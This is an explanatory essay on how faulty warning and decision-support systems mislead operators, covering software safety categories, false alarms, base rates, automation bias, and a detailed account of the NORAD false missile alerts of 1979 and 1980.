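# How errors in computer warning and decision-support systems mislead the people who rely on them

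## How a computer that only informs can lead to a wrong decision

A computer warning system monitors for one kind of event, such as a missile launch, an overloaded power line or a patient's falling blood pressure, and raises an alarm when its measurements suggest that the event is happening. A decision-support system gathers, interprets or ranks information, or recommends an action, for a person who then decides what to do. With both kinds of system, a person fires the weapon, opens the circuit breaker or gives the drug, and the computer influences that action only by affecting what the person knows or believes.

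A computer that only informs people can still have a very large influence on their decisions. In November 1979 and June 1980, computers at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that guards North America against air and missile attack, displayed Soviet missile attacks that were not happening. Officers had minutes to decide whether to believe the displays. Software safety engineers study how such wrong information reaches a screen, and human factors psychologists study what people do with it.

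### Computers that act and computers that inform

Software engineers began grading the roles that a computer can play in a dangerous process in the 1980s, and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, did much of the early work. At the lowest level, the computer supplies data when an operator asks for it. At the next level, it interprets the data and displays a conclusion, such as "possible collision" instead of two positions and two speeds. Above that, it recommends what to do. At a higher level still, it acts unless a supervisor stops it, and at the highest level, it acts without giving anyone the chance to stop it. Leveson (1987), in *Software Safety*, a teaching module for software engineers, distinguishes the human as controller from the human as monitor. The human becomes a monitor when the computer goes from recommending actions to taking them unless stopped.

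Computers that only inform can still do most of the reasoning behind a decision, even though the operator keeps all the formal authority. How much they do depends on what they display. An operator who sees the positions and speeds of two objects can work out the danger and notice if a number looks absurd. If the display shows only "possible collision", the operator has to look up the numbers to do this, and the system may not provide them.

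The US Defense Department's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, divides the gradation into five categories of software control. *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial* (Whitford, 2015) describes the categories and the analysis each one requires when the worst outcome is catastrophic, meaning a death or a loss of at least $10 million.

| Category | What the software does | Required analysis |
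|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls equipment with no possibility of safe intervention | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another control entity must complete | Requirements, architecture and design |
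| Influential | Generates safety-related information that an operator uses to decide | Requirements and architecture |
| No safety impact | Neither commands nor supplies safety information | None |

Software in the top four categories must also undergo safety-specific testing. Even so, nobody has to analyse the detailed design or code of "influential" software, and if the worst outcome is a permanent partial disability, testing alone is enough. The military's guidance justifies the ranking as a way to spend limited money and staff on the software with the most control over hazardous hardware. That is a sensible aim, but the ranking measures danger by control over hardware, and a missile-warning display controls no hardware.

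Whitford notes that the influential category covers only "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses only for marginal or negligible harm. Under a strict reading, a display whose error could kill people does not belong in the influential row, even though the matrix has a cell for it there. The classification then depends largely on whether the engineer thinks of the display as a source of decisions or as a screen.

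Leveson's module also gives an order of preference for safety measures. Designers should first remove the hazard, then prevent it from arising, then contain it with automatic devices. Warnings, procedures and training come last. This is good advice for an industrial press, but the designer of a system that warns of a hostile missile or a tumour has none of the earlier options and must rely entirely on warnings, procedures and training.

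### From the sensor to the decision

Six steps separate an event from a person's response, and a different kind of error can arise at each. These steps occur, for example, when an alert warns of two aircraft on converging paths.

The error can start in the sensor. A radar, for example, measures the range and bearing of whatever reflects its signal. It can fail or drift out of adjustment, or it can work correctly but measure the wrong thing, such as a flock of birds.

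**Processing.** Software joins successive echoes into a track, estimates speed and direction, and applies a rule for what counts as dangerously close. The rule may be wrong, or its designers may not have foreseen the situation. Leveson, in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, argues that software-related accidents almost always come from programs that correctly follow a mistaken or incomplete specification. Testing a program against its specification will not find these flaws.

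Data can be delayed, corrupted or lost in transmission, or arrive intact but be misinterpreted by the people who receive them. Hatanaka's *A Model-based Framework for Risk Assessment in Human-Computer Controlled Systems* gives the example of the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in September 1999. A ground software file used to model the spacecraft's path held thruster data in English units, although the interface specification required metric units. The error passed from the spacecraft team at Lockheed Martin in Colorado to the navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. After a nine-month flight, the orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere lower than planned.

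A display can mislead by showing an old value as if it were current, or by leaving out where a figure came from, how old it is and how it was processed. A correct warning can also come too late. Leveson's paper on automotive systems cites a US aviation safety notice about a stall warning, the alarm that a wing is about to lose lift. The warning could lag if the stall began while the flaps were moving, even though every component worked as specified.

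The operator may overlook the alert, misread it, or read it correctly and give it the wrong weight. The amount of information a person can use differs between a quiet shift and an emergency, and designers have to choose how much to show, and what type, for both.

Written procedures can make a computer's output close to a command, even when the computer is officially there only to inform. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) points out that airlines and regulators strictly instruct pilots to treat every message from the airborne collision-avoidance system as genuine and to respond at once. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US military cadets with the general public, similarly warns about military procedures that tell operators to carry out algorithmic recommendations without thinking critically about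 them.

Each step after the first uses only the output of the previous step, not the event itself, so a number in the wrong unit looks like any other number by the time it reaches a screen. This is why the list of software failures that Whitford takes from a US Navy safety handbook includes receiving wrong data, sending wrong data, and holding conflicting data, as well as functions that fail to run or run at the wrong time.

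### Names for the errors

A computer gives a false alarm, or false positive, when it warns of something that is not happening, and a miss, or false negative, when it fails to warn of something that is. Both terms describe the computer's errors. Alberdi and colleagues keep a separate count of errors for the computer and its user taken together. The pair makes no error if the operator rightly disbelieves a false alarm, but it fails if the operator ignores a correct one.

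Users make a commission error when they act on wrong computer output, and an omission error when they fail to act because the computer gave no warning. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues drew this distinction in laboratory studies of aviation monitoring, where they counted a commission error only if better evidence against the computer's output was available. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer advice in pathology, describes a still narrower measure, which counts an error only when a person first judges correctly and then gives way to wrong output. This excludes people who would have been wrong anyway, and so isolates the harm done by the advice.

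Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues introduced the phrase in a 1998 study of pilots in a simulated cockpit, who made both omission and commission errors. Joachim Meyer later distinguished compliance, which means acting when a warning system sounds, from reliance, which means not acting when it is silent. Excessive compliance produces commission errors, and excessive reliance produces omission errors. A person can have one problem without the other. For example, a nurse who no longer believes a monitor's alarms may still take its silence as proof that the patient is well.

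People can also rely too little on a good aid. In a 1997 paper that much of the field still follows, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called this disuse, in contrast to misuse, which is relying on automation too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for security flaws, notes in its summary of the human research that false alarms are a frequent cause of disuse.

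### Why a more sensitive detector gives more false alarms

Most detectors reduce their measurements to a score and sound an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Real events score higher on average than background noise, but the two ranges overlap, so any threshold in the overlap produces both false alarms and missed events.

Moving a detector's alarm threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In a hypothetical detector, scores follow a bell curve around 0 in quiet conditions, with a standard deviation (typical spread) of 1, and around 2 during real events, with the same spread. A threshold of 2 catches 50% of events and gives false alarms on about 2% of quiet readings. Lowering it to 1 catches 84% of events, with false alarms on 16% of quiet readings. Lowering it to 0 catches 98%, with false alarms on half of quiet readings. To reduce both kinds of error, an engineer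 has to measure something that separates events from noise more cleanly. If real events scored around 4, a threshold of 2 would catch 98% of them, with false alarms still at about 2%.

Even where a miss would be terrible and a false alarm merely annoying, setting a program's threshold low can be a mistake, because the extra false alarms can cause the person using the program to miss more. Alberdi and colleagues studied this in breast-cancer screening, in which specialists examine X-ray images and decide which women to recall for tests, while a program marks areas that might show cancer. Specialists want to account for each mark, and that takes time and attention away from searching the rest of the image. When a correct mark sits among many obviously false ones, a specialist may also conclude that all the marks in that image are meaningless and ignore the correct one.

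### What an alarm is worth

A detector's error rates do not determine how far to believe an alarm. That also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs at all, before anyone considers a warning. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

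P(attack | alarm) is the probability of an attack given that the alarm has sounded. The numerator covers real attacks that set off the alarm, and the denominator covers all alarms, true or false.

A missile warning system can be excellent by ordinary standards and still give alarms that are nearly always false, if attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 in 1,000,000. The system detects 99% of attacks, and in an hour without an attack it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. Over a billion hours, there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of the roughly 101,000 alarms would therefore be real.

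Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 per hour while the detector stays the same. A million hours would again include 1,000 attacks and 990 true alarms, but only about 100 false ones. An alarm would then have about a 91% chance of being real.

The same display warrants a belief of 1% in one case and 91% in the other only because the operators had reason to believe different things beforehand. An operator who wrongly thinks a crisis is under way will reach 91% by correct reasoning when the true figure is 1%. Political tension, a recent intelligence report or an alarming remark from a superior can each create that mistaken belief without any change to the display.

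The prior chance of a nuclear attack is a judgement, because no one can measure it the way they measure a circuit's failure rate. Two competent officers may differ about it by a factor of ten or more. The probability alone also doesn't determine what to do. A 1% chance of cancer may justify another X-ray, while a 1% chance of attack justifies urgent checking but cannot justify a retaliatory launch.

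An independent check helps a great deal. With the same invented figures, each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900 (99% divided by 1 in 10,000). A second alarm from a separate system with the same error rates would raise the peacetime probability from about 1% to about 99%. But if both systems take their data from one faulty source, the second alarm adds no evidence of an attack. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault corrupts several supposedly independent sources at once. Hatanaka describes a case from the Ariane 5 rocket, which had two identical guidance units so that one could take over if the other failed. On the first flight, in 1996, the same software error disabled the backup unit and then the main one.

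### The trouble with the word "over-reliance"

When someone makes a mistake by following a computer, investigators often blame over-reliance or complacency. Such terms can assume from the start that the person relied on the computer too much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, defines automation bias as the tendency to "overly rely" on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The word "overly" implies that some lower level of reliance would have been right, which is often hard to establish.

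In another invented example, an operator judges correctly 95 times in 100 without help and has an aid that is correct 99 times in 100. If the operator cannot tell when the aid is wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time, which cuts the errors from five to one. The remaining error will look afterwards like a clear case of over-reliance, and the inquiry will examine that error and not the four that the aid prevented. In the peacetime missile example, an officer who relaxes when the system is silent is also acting reasonably, because the chance of an attack in an hour without an alarm is about 1 in 100 million.

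Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance", meaning reliance that fits a rational decision process, and identify two ways it can still lead users to miss cancers. In the first, users learn that an unmarked area usually contains no cancer, so they search it less carefully and miss cancers that the program has missed. In the second, users know that a screening service can recall only so many women before it is overwhelmed. Since the program will prompt them about many doubtful cases, they require stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose image it has left unmarked. They may catch more cancers overall but still miss some that they would have caught without the program.

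Another problem with the explanation from misplaced trust is that people can depend on tools they do not trust. In the breast-screening study, the harmful effects occurred even though specialists reported mistrusting the program, and some of the evidence for dependence came from cancers that were hard to detect, where the specialists had little other information to use. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, whose work Alberdi and colleagues review, argue that operators under heavy workload know that an aid is imperfect but use it anyway to save attention for other tasks. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), trust shapes people's intention to rely on a tool, but time, workload and the wish to avoid risk also affect what they do.

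Even so, some users do seem to make real errors of judgement. Skitka and colleagues told participants that the automated aid was not completely reliable and that the other instruments were 100% reliable, but many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. This is hard to defend as rational. *Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) argues that participants in experiments may be solving a different problem from the one the experimenter intended, because they fill gaps in the instructions for themselves. This objection is a good one against vaguely described tasks, but it is weaker here because participants knew which source was infallible. Experiments would have to establish how often people make such errors.

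Studies also differ on what counts as the right amount of reliance. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) finds that some researchers define appropriate reliance as agreeing with an AI system when it is correct and disagreeing when it is wrong, while others use ratings of trust or ask people to bet on either the human's or the machine's next prediction. Nobody could agree only with correct output without already knowing the answer. A fairer test compares the person with an ideal reasoner who has the same information at the same moment, and the operator with the 99% aid passes that test.

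A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who use an aid that is almost never wrong get almost no practice in catching its errors and have good reason not to look for them.

The choice of label affects the choice of remedy. A manager who blames complacency will order training and reminders to stay vigilant. Alberdi and colleagues consider a stricter rule that requires users to record a provisional decision before they see the computer's marks. That might restore a careful search among users who had learned to rely on the absence of marks. It would not help with users who have raised their standard of evidence, and if they are already short of time, the extra step could make their search worse.

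## False missile warnings at NORAD, 1979 and 1980

In 1979, the US missile warning system consisted of sensors that detected launches, computers that combined and forwarded the sensors' data, and command posts where officers judged what the data meant. After false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican, to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the system worked and how it failed.

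Infrared satellites gave the first sign of an attack, because they could detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then tracked the missile. The PAVE PAWS radars looked for missiles launched from submarines off the east and west coasts, two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) looked for intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. Confirming a missile warning with two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects is called dual phenomenology. Some natural events produce an infrared signal like that of a rocket motor, but they do not produce the radar echo of an object flying towards North America.

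An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive. Submarine-launched missiles could arrive sooner and destroy many of the radars and command posts, so officers had to assume they would have full use of the system only briefly.

Four command posts received missile warning data: NORAD's, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; that of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, in Nebraska; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent their data directly to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent the results to the other three. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays for a submarine attack, one fed by the sensors and one by NORAD, but for radar tracks of intercontinental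 missiles he had only what NORAD sent him.

### Three levels of conference

When the data were ambiguous or suggested a threat, the four command posts began a formal conference. At the lowest level, the missile display conference, duty officers compared their data until NORAD's commander judged whether a threat existed. If he thought one might, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect US forces. The highest level, the missile attack conference, would bring in the president.

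Between January 1979 and the end of June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, or nearly seven a day. They held another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

The officers thus had constant practice in dismissing warnings, but little of it involved false data from a faulty computer or communications device. According to Hart and Goldwater, every routine conference followed either a real physical signal or a change in the position or set-up of a sensor. NORAD's spokesmen thought that faulty equipment produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

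Real objects also triggered two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon misidentified a rocket body about to fall out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile, according to a later posting by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before a threat assessment conference call began. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, joined the call within a minute. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, explains that the "fan" of one track, the range of places where the missile might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The call ended five minutes later, once the officers had established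 that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

### Simulated attack data on the live display, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's operational display and on the screens of the other command posts. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began the alerting procedures for a mass raid. An officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote an explanation for President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on through the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*.

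The simulation had been written to look like an attack, so its internal logic contained few signs that it was false. Within about a minute, however, officers at SAC, the Pentagon and NORAD had noticed that it was inconsistent with the sensor data. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. Brown wrote that the conference judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

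By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a plane from which the president could direct a nuclear war, had taken off without the president. Popular accounts describe a larger response. The Union of Concerned Scientists, for instance, says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any US nuclear force. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing in a top-secret memo and Carter could easily check the claim, so his version deserves more weight.

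Accounts also differ on how long the alarm lasted. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the transmission of the test data lasted three minutes, and NORAD declared after eight minutes that no attack was under way. The headline of another National Security Archive posting mentions 1,400 missiles on the screens and says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way. That conclusion contradicts everything else known about the event, and the headline may be missing a "no". The figure of 1,400 is compatible with Brown's if the other missiles in the simulation were land-based.

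According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with a commentary, the 1979 false warning occurred while NORAD was using software that simulated an attack to test its new computer system, known as 427M. The simulated data somehow passed into the regular warning display. The best-known explanation, which newspapers printed within days after Pentagon briefings, is that somebody loaded the wrong tape. *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) repeats a version in which a technician put a training tape into a computer. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls this a distortion. A tape may well have been involved, since a State Department cable to NATO governments referred to part of a test tape, but the documents do not support the simple story that a person picked up the wrong one.

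NORAD's investigators never established the cause. In a letter to the Air Force chief of staff, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, reported four months of testing by a review board that worked much like an aircraft accident inquiry (Hartinger, 1980). The suspect device was a "message generator recorder", but the board could not reproduce its failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

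Test data could reach the live system because NORAD had no separate computer for testing. Officials there told Hart, when he visited after the alarm, that they had seen the danger and asked for one. Their request had failed for lack of funds.

In November, Brown assured Carter that this could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and advance warning. Test data passed as real twice the following March. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how, on 5 March, the computer at a new radar site not yet in service classified a simulated target as a real one. The next day, during a test of a warning satellite's data link, a switch in the wrong position at a ground station in Australia caused test data to be sent out as real. Officers recognised both errors quickly, and no forces reacted. Before the 6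 March test, NORAD had given participants 72 hours' notice and opened a voice line between them, which prepared them for what they saw even though the new precautions had not kept test data out of the system.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev read about the November alarm and wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". US officials sent a dismissive reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, objected in a memo that false alerts were not rare and that he saw "complacency" in how officials handled them (State Department, 1979).

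### The alert of 3 June 1980, minute by minute

On 28 May 1980, the screen at SAC showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the screen at Fort Ritchie briefly showed 9,000. Nobody took alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Six days later, false figures appeared again, and the alert lasted half an hour.

The timeline below combines Hart and Goldwater's report, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which Brown sent to Carter on 7 June, and a NORAD chronology (Budura, 1980) in *3/6 June False Indications*. Minute zero is when the first false threat appeared at SAC, at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time.

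| Minute | What appeared on the screens | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | Pentagon: missiles marked as no threat, gone within seconds | No action |
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, soon rising to 200 | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2 | | SAC sent its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2 to 6 | SAC: display cleared | NORAD reported no threat; SAC's crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
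| 6 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 14 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed | Pentagon duty officer convened a missile display conference |
| 15 | | NORAD assessed the information as false |
| 24 | | Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
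| About 29 | | NORAD gave its formal assessment that there was no attack |
| 32 | | Threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | | SAC ended its alert |

The crew of the president's emergency plane also began preparing for take-off as soon as they received notice of a large submarine attack, according to a fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser sent to the Defense Secretary (Brzezinski, 1980). By the time they had taxied into position, the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told them to hold.

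The official accounts differ on some details. Hart and Goldwater say the Pacific plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, while the NORAD chronology puts the take-off before his formal message. Either way, the plane took off about ten minutes after NORAD had first assessed the information as false. The NORAD chronology also starts the incident at 0525. If that is Greenwich time, it is 1:25 a.m. in Washington, an hour earlier than in the senators' report. Press accounts differed more widely. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* reported that the June alerts had lasted three minutes each, which is roughly how long officers took to recognise the error, but the alerts themselves lasted far longer.

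A famous telephone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski may also date from this night. Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, writes in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. He had not woken his wife because he thought everyone would soon be dead. Gates blames exercise tapes, and the National Security Archive's 2012 commentary dates the call to 9 November 1979. Wright and Kimball (2019) date it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alert happened in the middle of the night and the false figures at SAC, 200 missiles and then 2,020 more, are close to those Gates remembered.

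### The recurrence on 6 June

NORAD's engineers installed software to intercept the false data if it appeared again. They also returned the computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and trace it. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, while the computers were still connected to the other command posts.

SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Seconds later, the Pentagon's showed 6 and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. The new software had failed to stop the false messages. Two minutes after the first figures appeared, SAC again sent its crews to start engines, and the Pentagon convened a missile display conference. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and the conference ended about four minutes after the incident began. False figures continued to appear for another ten minutes. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes into the incident.

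*Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, a White House memo written on the day of the incident, 6 June 1980, records that officers did not escalate it to a threat assessment conference and that the president's plane did not move. The congressional auditors' 1981 report lists 6 June as a fifth threat assessment conference, but this seems to be a mistake. The senators and the auditors agree that the error appeared during testing. If so, NORAD was looking for a fault on equipment that could still send bomber crews to their planes, seven months after test data on the live system had caused the first alarm.

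### How one chip produced 2,020 missiles

The June error arose in a communications multiplexer, a small computer that took correct results from the computers analysing the sensor data and put them into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly, even when there was nothing to report, so that everyone could check that the lines were working. Each had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. When an integrated circuit in the multiplexer failed, the multiplexer began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, in different fields and for different command posts.

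Changing some of the digits in a row of zeros to 2s produces most of the missile counts that appeared at SAC and the Pentagon: 2, 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020. In binary code a 0 and a 2 differ by a single bit, so one wrong bit was enough to turn "no missiles" into "two missiles". Stray 2s alone cannot produce the count of 9,000 at Fort Ritchie on 28 May or the count of 6 at the Pentagon on 6 June, and the official accounts do not explain either number.

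NORAD's officers could not see the missile warnings that SAC was receiving. Their own display got its data by a route that bypassed the multiplexer, and they had no screen showing what NORAD was sending out. When SAC telephoned about incoming missiles, the officers could say that their own display showed none, but they could not explain the source of SAC's warning.

The press emphasized that the chip cost 46 cents. Engineers at Ford Aerospace identified it as the cause, and several laboratories ruled out the tarnish on its pins as an explanation. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The chip is still the most likely cause, though this has not been proven.

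Chips sometimes fail, and even if one caused this false warning, a better message design would have made the failure harmless. The message used for routine tests of the line did not need to resemble an attack warning, and the system did not adequately check that the message leaving the multiplexer matched the one that had gone in. The Defense Department conceded "faulty message design" along with the failed chip.

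### Why the officers doubted the data and the crews still started their engines

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the June data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater, drawing on interviews with Air Force personnel, give three reasons. The sensors showed no missiles. The numbers that the other command posts received from NORAD changed in ways that made no sense for an attack. Officers at different command posts were also seeing different information, although it should have been the same everywhere. Brown added that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

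Dual phenomenology was meant to check one kind of sensor against another, but in June no sensor had made a mistake. It helped, somewhat unexpectedly, because satellite and PAVE PAWS data reached SAC and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD's faulty equipment. If every sensor had reported through NORAD alone, as BMEWS did, the officers at SAC would have had no direct evidence against the display, though they could still have checked by telephone.

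The officers were also lucky in the kind of error. Random 2s did not look much like a Soviet attack, and a report that 220 missiles had already landed was hard to believe when nobody had noticed any impacts. The November simulation was coherent and identical everywhere, so the officers had to rely much more on the fact that the sensors had detected no missiles.

SAC's crews started their engines on 3 June because the rules required it, whatever the duty officers believed. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) explains why. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept armed bombers in the air, out of reach of a surprise attack. By 1980 it kept them on the ground and relied on early warning to get them away in time. It therefore had to raise their alert status at any indication of an attack, "however unlikely" the scenario might later turn out to be.

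This rule is defensible. Starting an engine is a minor step that is easy to undo, the crews practised it regularly, and a submarine-launched missile would destroy any bomber still on the runway. A small probability of attack can therefore justify starting engines when it would not justify anything more. But such a rule gives the computer a direct effect on the forces. Although the officer at SAC officially made the decision, his instructions left him almost no discretion. On 3 June the false number 200 got crews into their aircraft in two minutes, even though the people who read it doubted it.

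### Whether the system "worked properly"

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war. They said "the total system worked properly" because people had correctly judged the erroneous information and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Brown made a similar argument to Carter after each alarm. He called the officers "human safeguards" and was confident that they would catch every false alert, whatever its cause.

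The record supports them on the narrow question of nuclear launch. Nobody convened a missile attack conference, no bomber took off, and people would have had to make many more decisions after starting the engines before an attack could happen. The claim about every future false alert goes well beyond this evidence. Officers had caught a handful of computer errors in peacetime, when their sensors were working and most of the errors were obviously absurd.

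Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces who has reconstructed the June alerts from the declassified documents, argues that having a human in the loop guaranteed very little, because the alerts continued after everyone knew the data were false. He sees no good reason for the threat assessment conference on 3 June, or even for the missile display conferences on either day. Operators had checklists, but none let them declare that they did not trust the machine. The planners had assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any moment, and Podvig thinks this assumption shaped both the procedures and the officers' supposedly independent judgement. He expects the problem to be worse with an AI-generated display, because a call to NORAD could not settle whether the warning was real if NORAD did not know how the system had produced its assessment.

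The timeline gives him considerable support. On 3 June, the Pentagon raised the level of the conference nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But by their own account, NORAD's commander could have ended the lower-level conference himself. The higher-level conference automatically triggered other actions, including the launch of the Pacific command plane, which stayed in the air for hours.

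The alert of 6 June is even harder to defend. By then the Pentagon, SAC and NORAD had a permanent telephone connection, called "Voice Tell", set up so that officers could override false computer data. Everyone knew the equipment was faulty. SAC still ordered its crews to start their engines, and it did not end the alert until 13 minutes after the conference had closed. In SAC's favour, false missiles were still appearing for most of that time, and its crews had already shut their engines down.

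Little in the documents shows that the operators believed the numbers on the screen, however, so Podvig goes too far when he suggests that they gave them great weight. The officers at SAC and the Pentagon weighed the evidence well, so this was not automation bias, but they then carried out procedures that took no account of their conclusion. A different instruction to SAC's duty officer would have kept the crews out of their planes, whereas more vigilance or better training in scepticism would have changed very little.

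Despite their verdict, the senators noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the June data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a true one.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose research the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same false warning could have been much more dangerous during a crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. Wright makes the same point about tests. The Soviet Union carried out 50 to 60 test launches a year, so if they came at random, there was only about a 0.3% chance that one would fall within a given half-hour alert. Most tests followed tracks that officers could quickly dismiss, but the March launches, an ordinary exercise, had produced one that seemed to threaten Oregon.

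### What NORAD changed, and what the auditors found

NORAD first switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, at the price of losing some of the displays that its officers used for detailed attack assessment. Hart and Goldwater list four main corrections, the last of which they describe as an interim change:

- New programs traced each message through its preparation to make sure that what went out matched what had gone in.
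- A new display at NORAD showed what it was sending to the other command posts.
- The line-check message no longer looked like an attack warning. It reported only the state of the communications, and any message that did contain missile numbers set off an alert at NORAD.
- SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack, now had in most conditions to compare NORAD's data with the data that came directly from the sensors.

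Budura's chronology gives a stricter version of the last of these corrections, in which SAC would not move its forces until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data had arrived. The first three corrections dealt with the June fault and others like it. The change at SAC could also stop errors that nobody had foreseen, because it applied however the false number had arisen. However, SAC might lose time in a real attack, which was presumably why the old rule had existed.

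*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), attributes the failures to faulty procedures and insufficient checks of outgoing messages. By then NORAD had a separate $16 million test centre, which GAO expected to prevent a repeat of the November 1979 false warning. NORAD had earlier asked for such a facility but not received one. NORAD's commander in chief also now had to release every outgoing warning message.

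More broadly, GAO criticized the 427M system, which by then had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed to process data as they arrived. NORAD had to postpone 49 warning requirements because the machines lacked capacity. Responsibility for the project was split among four Air Force contract offices and eight contractors, and only one of the offices was at NORAD. An Air Force inspection found the system $80 million to $100 million over budget and more than three years late.

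Senators Hart and Goldwater had complained that NORAD had to buy its warning computers under the same rules as the military's payroll machines, and they wanted an exemption. GAO disagreed, having found no link between those rules and either the delays or the false alarms. It recommended letting NORAD choose suitable computers but still requiring it to buy them competitively. It also wanted an uninterruptible power supply for the warning computers at Cheyenne Mountain, which still lacked one, and it expected NORAD to replace the whole system by 1988.

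GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), testimony given to Congress four years after the auditors' earlier testimony, credits NORAD with addressing the known causes and adding redundant systems, but the false events had not stopped. NORAD's computers and those of the other commands still did not process data identically, so two command posts could disagree even when nothing had broken. The power supply was due that November, and modern computers would not be ready until 1992 at the earliest.

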